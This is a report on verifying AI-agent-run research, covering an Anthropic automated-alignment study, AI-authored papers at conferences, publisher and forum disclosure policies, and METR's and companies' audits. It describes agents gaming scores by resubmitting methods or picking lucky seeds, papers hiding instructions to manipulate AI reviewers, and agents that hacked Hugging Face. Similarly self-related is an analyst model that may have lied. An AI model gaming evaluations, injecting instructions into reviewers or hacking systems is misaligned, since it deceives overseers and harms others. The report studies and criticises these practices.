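The winner for each behaviour was the best of roughly 150 methods, so its score is biased upwards, as the paper acknowledges. To limit this bias, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, with no changes allowed afterwards. They also kept a further benchmark in a separate account that the agents could not read, and did not name it in the agents' instructions. They used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested their choice with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations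 that might provoke bad behaviour and another scores the responses. Petri was a cleaner test because nobody had used it to select these methods.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also beat the original models in almost all the Petri tests, and their gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the methods have a real effect. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and scored the Petri conversations, so the agents and their judge came from the same model family.

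Another experiment shows why the hidden tests were necessary. The researchers had agents optimise performance on a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second.

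High scores are also less informative about differences between good methods. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. For deception, the original model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. If the winner was ranked first partly by luck, that could explain why it did no better than the mid-ranked method, though the paper suggests other explanations, such as a limit on how much these small models can improve.

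The tests for side effects were too small to detect moderate harm. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for a wider audience, says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper says the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities. On an instruction-following test, scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study rejected a method only if the drop was statistically clear, which required a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. No single fall met that standard, but ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance.

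The agents' best methods beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents learned from successive attempts.

People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and a second expert reviewed every human idea. Claude models did most of the other checking. One compared each method's code with the rules, and another compared the code with the description. A later check for cheating found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The paper does not describe anyone auditing the winning methods' code line by line.

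An earlier version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The code and benchmarks are public, but as of December 2026 no outside team appears to have published a replication. A team could write its own code from the agents' descriptions, since the automated check rejected any that left out a detail needed to reproduce the method.

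## How have journals, conferences and preprint servers responded?

Few readers will replicate a result themselves, so most rely on a journal or conference to check it. But reviewers usually work from the manuscript. Two events in 2025 tested how well peer review handles manuscripts that the organisers know were written by an AI system.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

In 2025 a team from Sakana AI and several universities submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board had given permission. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the experiment.

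The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about the limits of deep learning. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

The organisers said the successful paper would very likely have been accepted, but the team withdrew it. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the reviews, because it did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed how to disclose and evaluate such work.

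The workshop had a lower standard than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. The team's researchers judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

The reviewers scored manuscripts, and the only code check that Lu and colleagues describe is one the team did itself before submitting. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers for fit with the topic, formatting, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The reviewers therefore never saw the projects that failed this check, although Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementation among the system's common faults.

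Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair defence of the papers, which nobody edited. But the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had already selected, and the rate for everything the system writes is probably lower.

Other AI-generated papers have passed review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* mentions one by a system called Carl at an ICLR 2025 workshop and another by Zochi at the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Both systems require people to verify the work at three points. Luo and colleagues worry that such successes will tempt unscrupulous researchers to flood conferences with AI-generated papers under their own names.

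### Agents4Science

Agents4Science was a conference for AI-generated papers. AI systems were the main authors and did most of the reviewing, and people could be co-authors. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

Authors had to complete two checklists. One covered methods and ethics, and came from NeurIPS. The other asked how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage, authors chose one of four levels:

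| Level | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

The most common answer was D at every stage, which authors gave for 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more. But the difference amounts to about four accepted papers, and chance could easily explain it. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same for submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

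The scale gives readers more information than a bare statement that the authors used AI, but like the checklists discussed earlier, it doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

The conference received 315 submissions, and the organisers rejected 62 because they were incomplete. Three language models then scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

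The AI reviewers' scores differed widely, averaging 2.30 from GPT-5 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 2.73 points. It rated one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished their experiments or reported only the good results. The paper alone did not show which had happened, but an execution log probably would have.

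The organisers also ran two automated checks on every submission. The first searched the web for each reference, and it flagged at least one reference in 142 papers and found no problem in the other 111. A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented, so the organisers posted a public notice of concern with examples. The second check found hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

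It is less clear whether anyone checked the code. Bianchi and colleagues do not mention a check. Trehan and Chopra, whose paper the conference accepted, say theirs passed a code audit by the organisers, so at least some papers seem to have been audited. Whatever the audit involved, it missed a lot, since FabScore later found fabricated claims in 16 of the 27 accepted papers it examined.

### Rules for authors

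Most journals and conferences expect authors to be human, and have extended their existing rules on authorship and honesty to cover AI. The rules of four organisations show the range.

*Ethical Publishing Practice*, from the non-profit scientific journal publisher PLOS, sets out what authors must disclose. PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* lists the checks its staff make and the journals that require code. PLOS clarified its AI rules in 2026, and Routledge (2026) explained the changes to authors and readers of *PLOS Medicine* in a 2 December editorial, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

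The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations for medical journals, including *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. ICLR's 2026 policy covers research as well as writing. *NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure* (2026) summarises the rules NeurIPS set for 2025.

| Rules | What authors must disclose | Code or logs required | Who checks the code | Penalty |
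|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS | The tools, how the authors used them and checked their output, and which parts of the work they affected | Code at *PLOS Computational Biology* only; no logs | No code check among the routine checks PLOS lists | Rejection, retraction or an editorial notice; PLOS may inform the authors' institution |
| ICLR, 2026 | Any use of a language model | Neither, under the AI policy | The authors | Possible rejection without review |
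| NeurIPS, 2025 | Use of a language model as part of the method | Neither, under the AI policy | The authors; reviewers need not verify every line | Possible loss of publication status |
| ICMJE | Which tool, and for what purpose | Neither | No one is assigned | None; journals set their own policies |

PLOS asks for the most useful information, because authors must describe how they evaluated the AI's output. In the spam comparison, they would have to report that a colleague re-ran the script but no one read it. According to *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, authors currently have to disclose AI-assisted analysis code but not corrections to spelling, grammar and phrasing.

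ICLR allows authors to submit a study produced entirely by a language model, provided that they disclose this and a person takes responsibility. They must also verify whatever the model contributed, but the 2026 policy did not require them to explain how.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR offers a sample disclosure section that invites authors to elaborate on how they reviewed AI-assisted work. One of its examples is a statement that the authors verified AI-generated code and tested it for correctness. This is much closer to what readers need, but authors should also say who tested the code, because an agent's own tests can repeat the mistakes in its code.

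The NeurIPS rule is more ambiguous. NeurIPS asked authors to describe a language model's role in the experimental setup if it was an important part of implementing the method. Researchers who study language models will know that this applies to them, but those who had an agent write an ordinary evaluation script might decide that the script is not part of the method, even though a mistake in it could reverse their conclusion.

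Some policies don't cover the use of AI in the research itself. Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* quotes one publisher's policy that applies only to the writing process and explicitly excludes the use of AI to analyse data. Under such a policy, authors may have to disclose using a chatbot to polish a paragraph, but would not have to disclose using an agent to do the whole analysis.

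#### Statements in every paper

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now publish an AI disclosure statement with every paper. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) say that the statement must name the AI tools used and the tasks they performed, and that there should be no "penalty" for using AI.

The consultation on the proposed global standard is considering the same idea.

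#### Prompts

Some organisations ask for the prompts, which are part of an execution log. The autonomous agents conference AAMAS's *POLICY on AI-ASSISTED TECHNOLOGIES* requires the prompt, tool and version when AI helped to create hypotheses or methods. It permits AI-written code for experiments. The medical journal PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires the full prompt behind any AI-generated research results, with the date and time of the query.

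Publishers also differ in what they ask authors to report about their use of AI. According to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, Frontiers asks authors to list their prompts in the supplementary material, and BMJ asks them to consider adding a summary of the inputs, the outputs and how they reviewed the outputs. *Science* has asked for full prompts since November 2023. Since early 2023, *Nature* has asked authors to document their use of language models in the methods section.

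Readers can understand a single question to a chatbot from the prompt, but a prompt tells them much less about what an agent did while working alone for hours. The prompt for the spam comparison might be one sentence long, and readers could not learn from it that the agent tried 40 settings.

### Preprint servers

Preprint servers publish papers without peer review, so their moderators decide what to accept after a fairly quick look. AI-generated papers strain this system because they take little time to write, but moderators still have to read them.

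In *SocArXiv releases AI policy*, Cohen, the director of the social science preprint server SocArXiv, explains that the server turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025. It accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. The pause applied to papers on the topic regardless of who had written them. The server introduced it to relieve moderators and allow time to write a policy.

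The new policy aims to keep out fraudulent research, reduce the volume of AI-generated text and encourage honest disclosure. People make the decisions, and Cohen rules out deferring to automated systems. The server makes "no promise of an algorithmically pure policy" but will handle appeals. Authors are free to take AI-generated papers elsewhere, such as to aiXiv, which accepts them.

This is a reasonable way to protect volunteers' time, but it does not check the results. Cohen doesn't want moderators to spend too much time on each paper, and a code audit takes hours.

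arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has asked authors since January 2023 to report significant use of AI text generators. In October 2025 its computer science section also stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, partly because language models had made them so easy to produce. Research papers, where unaudited results appear, were not affected.

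### Enforcement

Nair, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, changed its retraction guidelines in August 2025. The guidelines now list undisclosed AI involvement as a reason to retract a paper, alongside paper mills and identity theft.

Penalties deter people only if organisers are likely to detect violations, and organisers mostly look for signs of AI in the text. For example, the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to write the paper, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS organisers announced that they would request evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total.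 Submissions without such evidence risked rejection without review.

The rule against AI-written text makes sense for essays, which rarely depend on code. It would work poorly for experimental research, because a study with audited code would break the rule if AI had written the report, and a human-written paper would comply even if no one had read its code.

In November 2025, people complained about ICLR papers and reviews that language models seemed to have written. ICLR responded that undisclosed use of language models and false claims both broke its rules. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that the organisers used detection software only to decide which papers senior reviewers should examine, not as evidence in itself. This is sensible because such software is often wrong. Reviewers who submitted false claims or invented references could have their own papers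 rejected.

Detection software analyses prose, so it cannot reveal that an agent ran the experiments if a person wrote them up. Editors must then rely on authors to disclose this, and few do. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI in manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals. At the JAMA Network journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were to correct or refine language.

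The true rate of AI use is probably much higher than the disclosed rate. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites evidence of AI-generated text in nearly 90% of published orthopaedic papers, although public disclosure in the field is still very rare. Detection errors may inflate that number but are unlikely to explain the whole gap between detected and disclosed use.

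### The proposal to require logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recommend that journals and conferences require anyone who submits research by an AI scientist system to provide the generated code and logs of the entire process. They want journals and conferences to audit both instead of relying on the paper alone. They also ask developers to build systems that document every step and to release the records.

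Their main evidence is the test described earlier, in which an AI auditor's accuracy rose from 51% with only the paper to 74% with the logs and code. Logs made it easier to spot badly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics and selection from many runs, because they contain the results that the paper omits. Code helped most when the program did not do what the paper described, or when test data had leaked into training.

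Logs can also explain a choice that looks like selective reporting in the paper. When Agent Laboratory reported only one of two accuracy measures, the logs showed that it had chosen that measure while planning, before it had any results. A reader who saw only the flattering number in the paper might have accused it of hiding the other one.

Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs. But the case for requiring logs does not depend much on the method's exact accuracy, because readers need a record of the attempts to know whether an agent made one or forty.

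*AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published by Trattner in *PLOS Biology* on 3 December 2026, proposes a lighter alternative. Trattner objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and suggests that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work so that others can check them.

For the spam comparison, a decision record might note that the agent chose the metric and that the employee accepted it without looking at alternatives. An editor could read that in a minute. But people can only record decisions they notice, and the employee did not know that the script skipped 50 messages. Software can save a full log without anyone judging what matters, so a decision record works better as a guide to the log than as a replacement for it.

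### Objections to the proposal

#### Reviewers' time

The most obvious objection is that reviewers already have too much to do. If each of the 253 papers reviewed for Agents4Science came with a 600-line script, reading them all at the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier would take 759 hours. Logs can take even longer. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the logs from their small study.

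Organisers could reduce the work by auditing only the papers they intend to accept. The American Economic Association already re-runs code at this stage. Reading the scripts for the 48 accepted papers would take 144 hours. Reviewers can also search a log for the number of runs, or for the run that produced the main result, instead of reading all of it.

Replacing human reviewers with AI ones would save more time, but the evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer that works from the paper and compared its decisions with those of ICLR. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, so it is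 not strict enough for a conference that expects many weak papers.

#### Confidentiality

A log may contain passwords, patient data or the authors' unpublished ideas. It may also include usernames or folder names that identify the authors, which would undermine anonymous review.

A reviewer who pasted an agent's log into a public chatbot to audit it would break confidentiality rules. PLOS forbids reviewers and editors from uploading unpublished submissions to generative AI tools, and ICMJE advises against uploading them to any AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree.

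Conferences also disagree about how much AI reviewers may use. NeurIPS banned reviewers from using any AI in its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, while its main track ran an experiment with approved AI support. The *LLM Policy* of ICML, another leading AI conference, offered two options for 2026. Authors could insist on the stricter one only if they followed it when reviewing other people's papers.

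Under the ICML rules, an AI tool is privacy-compliant if its provider does not train on the data and limits how long it keeps them, or if the reviewer's institution runs the tool itself. One solution could be for journals to audit logs with a tool that meets this standard and ask for the authors' consent at submission. PLOS already reserves the right to use AI tools in its own checks.

Authors could remove passwords and personal data before they submit a log, but they could also remove embarrassing runs. If software numbered each entry and stored a digital fingerprint of it outside the agent's and authors' control, an editor would see that an entry was missing or altered and could ask why, without seeing the private material.

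#### Manipulation

An author who knows that an AI auditor will read the log may try to influence it. Two Agents4Science submissions contained instructions aimed at AI reviewers, and a log has far more places to hide them than a paper does. ICLR treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as attempted collusion. Journals can apply the same rule to logs and code, and scan both for such instructions, as the Agents4Science organisers did with papers.

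Authors can also avoid the requirement by not mentioning the agent, so the rule would burden only those who are honest about using one. This is the hardest objection to answer. Requiring code from all authors, as *PLOS Computational Biology* does, would remove part of the incentive to hide an agent's involvement and answer the complaint that AI-generated research faces a double standard. But it would not produce logs, since people who write their own code rarely record every command.

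### Partial adoption

The AI policies of PLOS, ICMJE and ICLR 2026 do not require execution logs. Several organisations have each adopted parts of Luo and colleagues' proposal. AAMAS requires prompts in some cases, *PLOS Computational Biology* requires code, and the American Economic Association re-runs authors' code. STAI-X 2026, which used an automated first check of the code, came closer to the proposal.

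If the global standard only requires authors to say whether they kept logs, they may not have to show them to anyone. But an editor who doubted a result would know whether there were logs to ask for.

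## How have research forums and AI companies responded?

Many results about AI first appear on a forum or a company's website, where no journal editor can ask for the logs. The forum's moderators or the company decides how much readers learn about an AI agent's role in the work.

### LessWrong's rules

In March 2025 LessWrong told authors that if they used AI, they must vouch for everything in the post and leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. First-time authors could not use AI text. Established authors were supposed to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word report. That is enough time to read the report several times, but only about 130 lines of code at the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for a code audit.

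Under the 2025 rules for posts by AI agents, which still apply, an agent needs a human collaborator who puts substantial thought and time into the content and vouches for it. The only exception is for an agent that has little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

LessWrong replaced its earlier rules on AI-written text in March 2026. Text that a language model wrote or substantially edited must now go in a block that names the model, or in a labelled section that readers can collapse. Software scans posts and rejects those that seem to contain too much unlabelled AI text.

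The moderators draw on an essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which argues that readers care about the thinking behind the words and that a language model's text has none. The moderators rely on the weaker claim that AI text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. A reader who asks why the author is so confident about something may find that the author neither wrote the sentence nor believes it.

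The rules exempt code, as well as facts and arguments that a person found with a model's help but described in their own words. A post about an experiment that an agent designed and ran therefore needs no label if a person writes it up. But that person may know about the experiment only second-hand. In the spam comparison, the employee could sincerely write that B was right 91.2% of the time while knowing only what the agent had reported about the script. The 2026 rules do not repeat the instruction to leave out unverified information.

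### Objections from LessWrong users

One commenter on the new rules cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about who had written the sentences, and suggested flagging model-supplied facts that no one had independently verified. Another user replied that this was ordinary bad research, like a careless web search. The commenter answered that many people overestimate how reliable their model is, so they make more confident mistakes. This is a particular problem with agent-run research, because people who read only the agent's report never see the script, whereas even a careless web search shows them the sources.

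Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the label would make readers skip good posts. Nanda often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in Nanda's style, and edits the result. Nanda suggested either a scale showing how much AI had contributed or a statement that the author stands by the post as if they had written all of it.

A moderator replied that calling a post "50% AI written" would not restore its value as the author's testimony, since a model can invent experiences such as "I was surprised by X". The moderator also did not trust authors to judge whether they stood by every sentence, because even highly rated users had got this wrong. The moderators did agree that lightly edited dictation needs no label, and said the detector would not have flagged any of the four posts Nanda was worried about.

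If experienced authors misjudge whether a text says what they mean, readers should also be cautious when an author says, without giving details, that they checked an agent's code.

Several readers did not notice where the AI-written block in the announcement began or ended, because it differed from the rest mainly in its font. A moderator said the design was meant to let curious readers find out who wrote a passage without constantly reminding them. The moderator feared that authors would be discouraged from using more obtrusive blocks.

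### A correction in the comments

*Solar Storms*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a severe solar storm could destroy the large transformers that power grids depend on. A person wrote almost all of the text, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research. The moderators chose to recommend the post to readers.

Commenters soon found errors. An AI-generated diagram showed electric currents in the upper atmosphere in the wrong places. A footnote attributed losses to China, but the cited source attributed them to theft by all countries. Later, Jeffrey Heninger, who has worked on plasma physics, showed the post to a specialist and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". But he agreed that solar activity can seriously affect power grids.

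The author removed the footnote, corrected other passages and put a warning at the top of the post. The author also regretted not consulting experts before publishing, and began to contact them. Readers can now see both the post and the objections to it, which they rarely can with a journal article. But the moderators had recommended the post before the author corrected it, and the most serious correction depended on a physicist happening to read the post.

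The writer Gwern argued in the comments that fixing individual mistakes was not enough, because the mistakes showed that the research process was unreliable. A moderator thought the post was no worse than one based on newspaper articles, but admitted having "no idea" how many facts the author had checked against primary sources. Another commenter pointed out that newspapers have fact-checking standards and a reputation to lose. After Heninger's comment, a moderator tentatively accepted that the post contained more errors than they would have wanted, and was less sure about having recommended it.

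The 2026 rules would not have required a label on this post, because a person wrote it. Commenters could at least compare its claims with published research, whereas readers of the experiment on planted notes, described earlier, had no working link to the code.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum is a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. Its policy originally required authors to disclose at the top of a post if AI had written substantial parts of it, and let readers decide whether to keep reading (EA Forum, 2026).

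The moderators dropped this requirement on 3 July 2026 because authors disclosed both too much and too little. Some added a disclosure when they had used AI only for research, or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The site now scans every post with a detection program called Pangram and labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or gives it no label. Readers decide whether to read a labelled post, and authors can dispute the label.

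The moderators say that Pangram has been remarkably accurate, but it can analyze only the text. They also considered disclosures about research use unnecessary, although a reader of an agent-run study needs that information. Their guidelines recommend, but do not require, checking the sources for any statistics a model finds.

The table shows how the two forums would treat three versions of the spam report if their detectors worked perfectly:

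| How the authors produced the report | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| An agent did the study and wrote the report; no one read the code | AI block | "~Entirely AI Written" |
| An agent did the study and a person wrote the report; no one read the code | No label | No label |
| An agent did the study and wrote the report; a person audited the code | AI block | "~Entirely AI Written" |

The version in the second row has no warning, although its result is no better supported than the first row's. The version in the third row has the best support but gets the same label as the first.

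A commenter on the EA Forum similarly objected that people can repeat an AI's mistakes in their own words, or use AI to write up research they have checked carefully. Another user replied that they wanted to know whether they were talking to a person, and that readers' votes would sort good research from bad. Voters who see only the text cannot tell that a script skips 50 messages, though they may well vote down a dull or implausible post.

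### METR's disclosure

Some organisations disclose their use of AI analysis in much more detail than either forum requires. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says near the beginning that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

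Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Each person would have had to read about 70 a day to finish them all. They gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check it, but both the transcripts and the analysis were often hard to understand. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

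METR expects that other errors remain. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so the report may describe their behaviour too charitably or exaggerate how impressive it was. The model may also have lied, because copies of it had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected them.

They are therefore less confident in their account than in accounts of simpler incidents. They think that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that no one could have done a similar investigation without AI in the time available.

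Readers therefore know which model did the analysis, what kinds of mistakes it made and which way it may have slanted the findings. Similar reports could help readers further by marking each finding as confirmed by a person or taken from an agent.

### Google DeepMind's proposals

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. For example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist, a DeepMind agent, chose three. It took laboratory tests on human liver cells to show that two of the agent's choices worked and neither of Peltz's did.

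The essay proposes several ways to increase the capacity for testing and review:

- Public research bodies should open their laboratories to people who want to test computer-generated hypotheses, for instance by renting out bench space.
- Governments should invest in automated laboratories and consider shared facilities, since few institutions could afford their own.
- Peer reviewers should be able to use agents, which organisations could first test on fairly objective tasks such as finding errors.
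- Researchers should document their use of AI more clearly, perhaps with "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs that led to the main insights.

DeepMind has set up a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds outside scientists to test hypotheses they developed with AI agents. It concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster.

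More laboratory capacity would help with replication in fields such as biology, but it would do little for a data analysis that still needs someone to read the script. Like Trattner's decision records, the cards would omit anything the authors did not think to record, perhaps including the other 39 runs.

The essay is aimed at policymakers and research funders and does not set rules for DeepMind's own papers. DeepMind also has an interest in another of the essay's recommendations, that governments ensure scientists have access to the best agents.

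### Anthropic's checks on its own studies

Anthropic has described its checks separately for each study. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on nine Claude agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days.

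The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' environment. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score, and the researchers kept important logs where the agents could not delete them. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could choose methods by their test scores, and the 97% figure is probably too high. Wen and colleagues report that agents picked out lucky random seeds this way. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

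Two further tests give a better idea of how useful the methods are. When the researchers tried two of them on new tasks, one worked for both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The article reports this and links to the code, but its opening summary says automating this kind of research "is already practical" without mentioning the Sonnet result.

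In the August 2026 study of bad behaviour in small models, described earlier, the agents produced more methods than people could re-run, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner built the checks into the software. The evaluation program refused to score a method until AI monitors had approved its code, and any later edit cancelled the approval. This ensured that the monitors had read the same code that produced the score, which a journal cannot assume when authors upload their files after the experiment. However, the agents and the monitor that checked for cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor was not independent. Anthropic released the software that ran the study and acknowledged that it had not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

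According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also sells a product, Claude Science, that includes a reviewer agent to audit citations and calculations before publication. This does not show how Anthropic checks its own papers. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a general rule on who must check agent-run research before the company releases it.

### Speed and candour

Publishing without formal review is faster than peer review, which often takes months. METR released its report ten days after the investigators' last visit to OpenAI. For a security incident, an early account with clear warnings may be more useful than a better-checked one that arrives after companies have decided how to respond.

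But readers then depend on what authors choose to reveal. METR could have left out its agents' mistakes, and Anthropic could have left out the disappointing test on Sonnet. *Solar Storms* at first mentioned its AI research only in the closing acknowledgements, and the author moved the disclosure to the top after readers complained.

Forums could reduce this dependence by asking everyone who posts an experiment to say who else, if anyone, re-ran the code and who read it. "No one" would be an acceptable answer, and if a poster named someone, commenters could ask for evidence.
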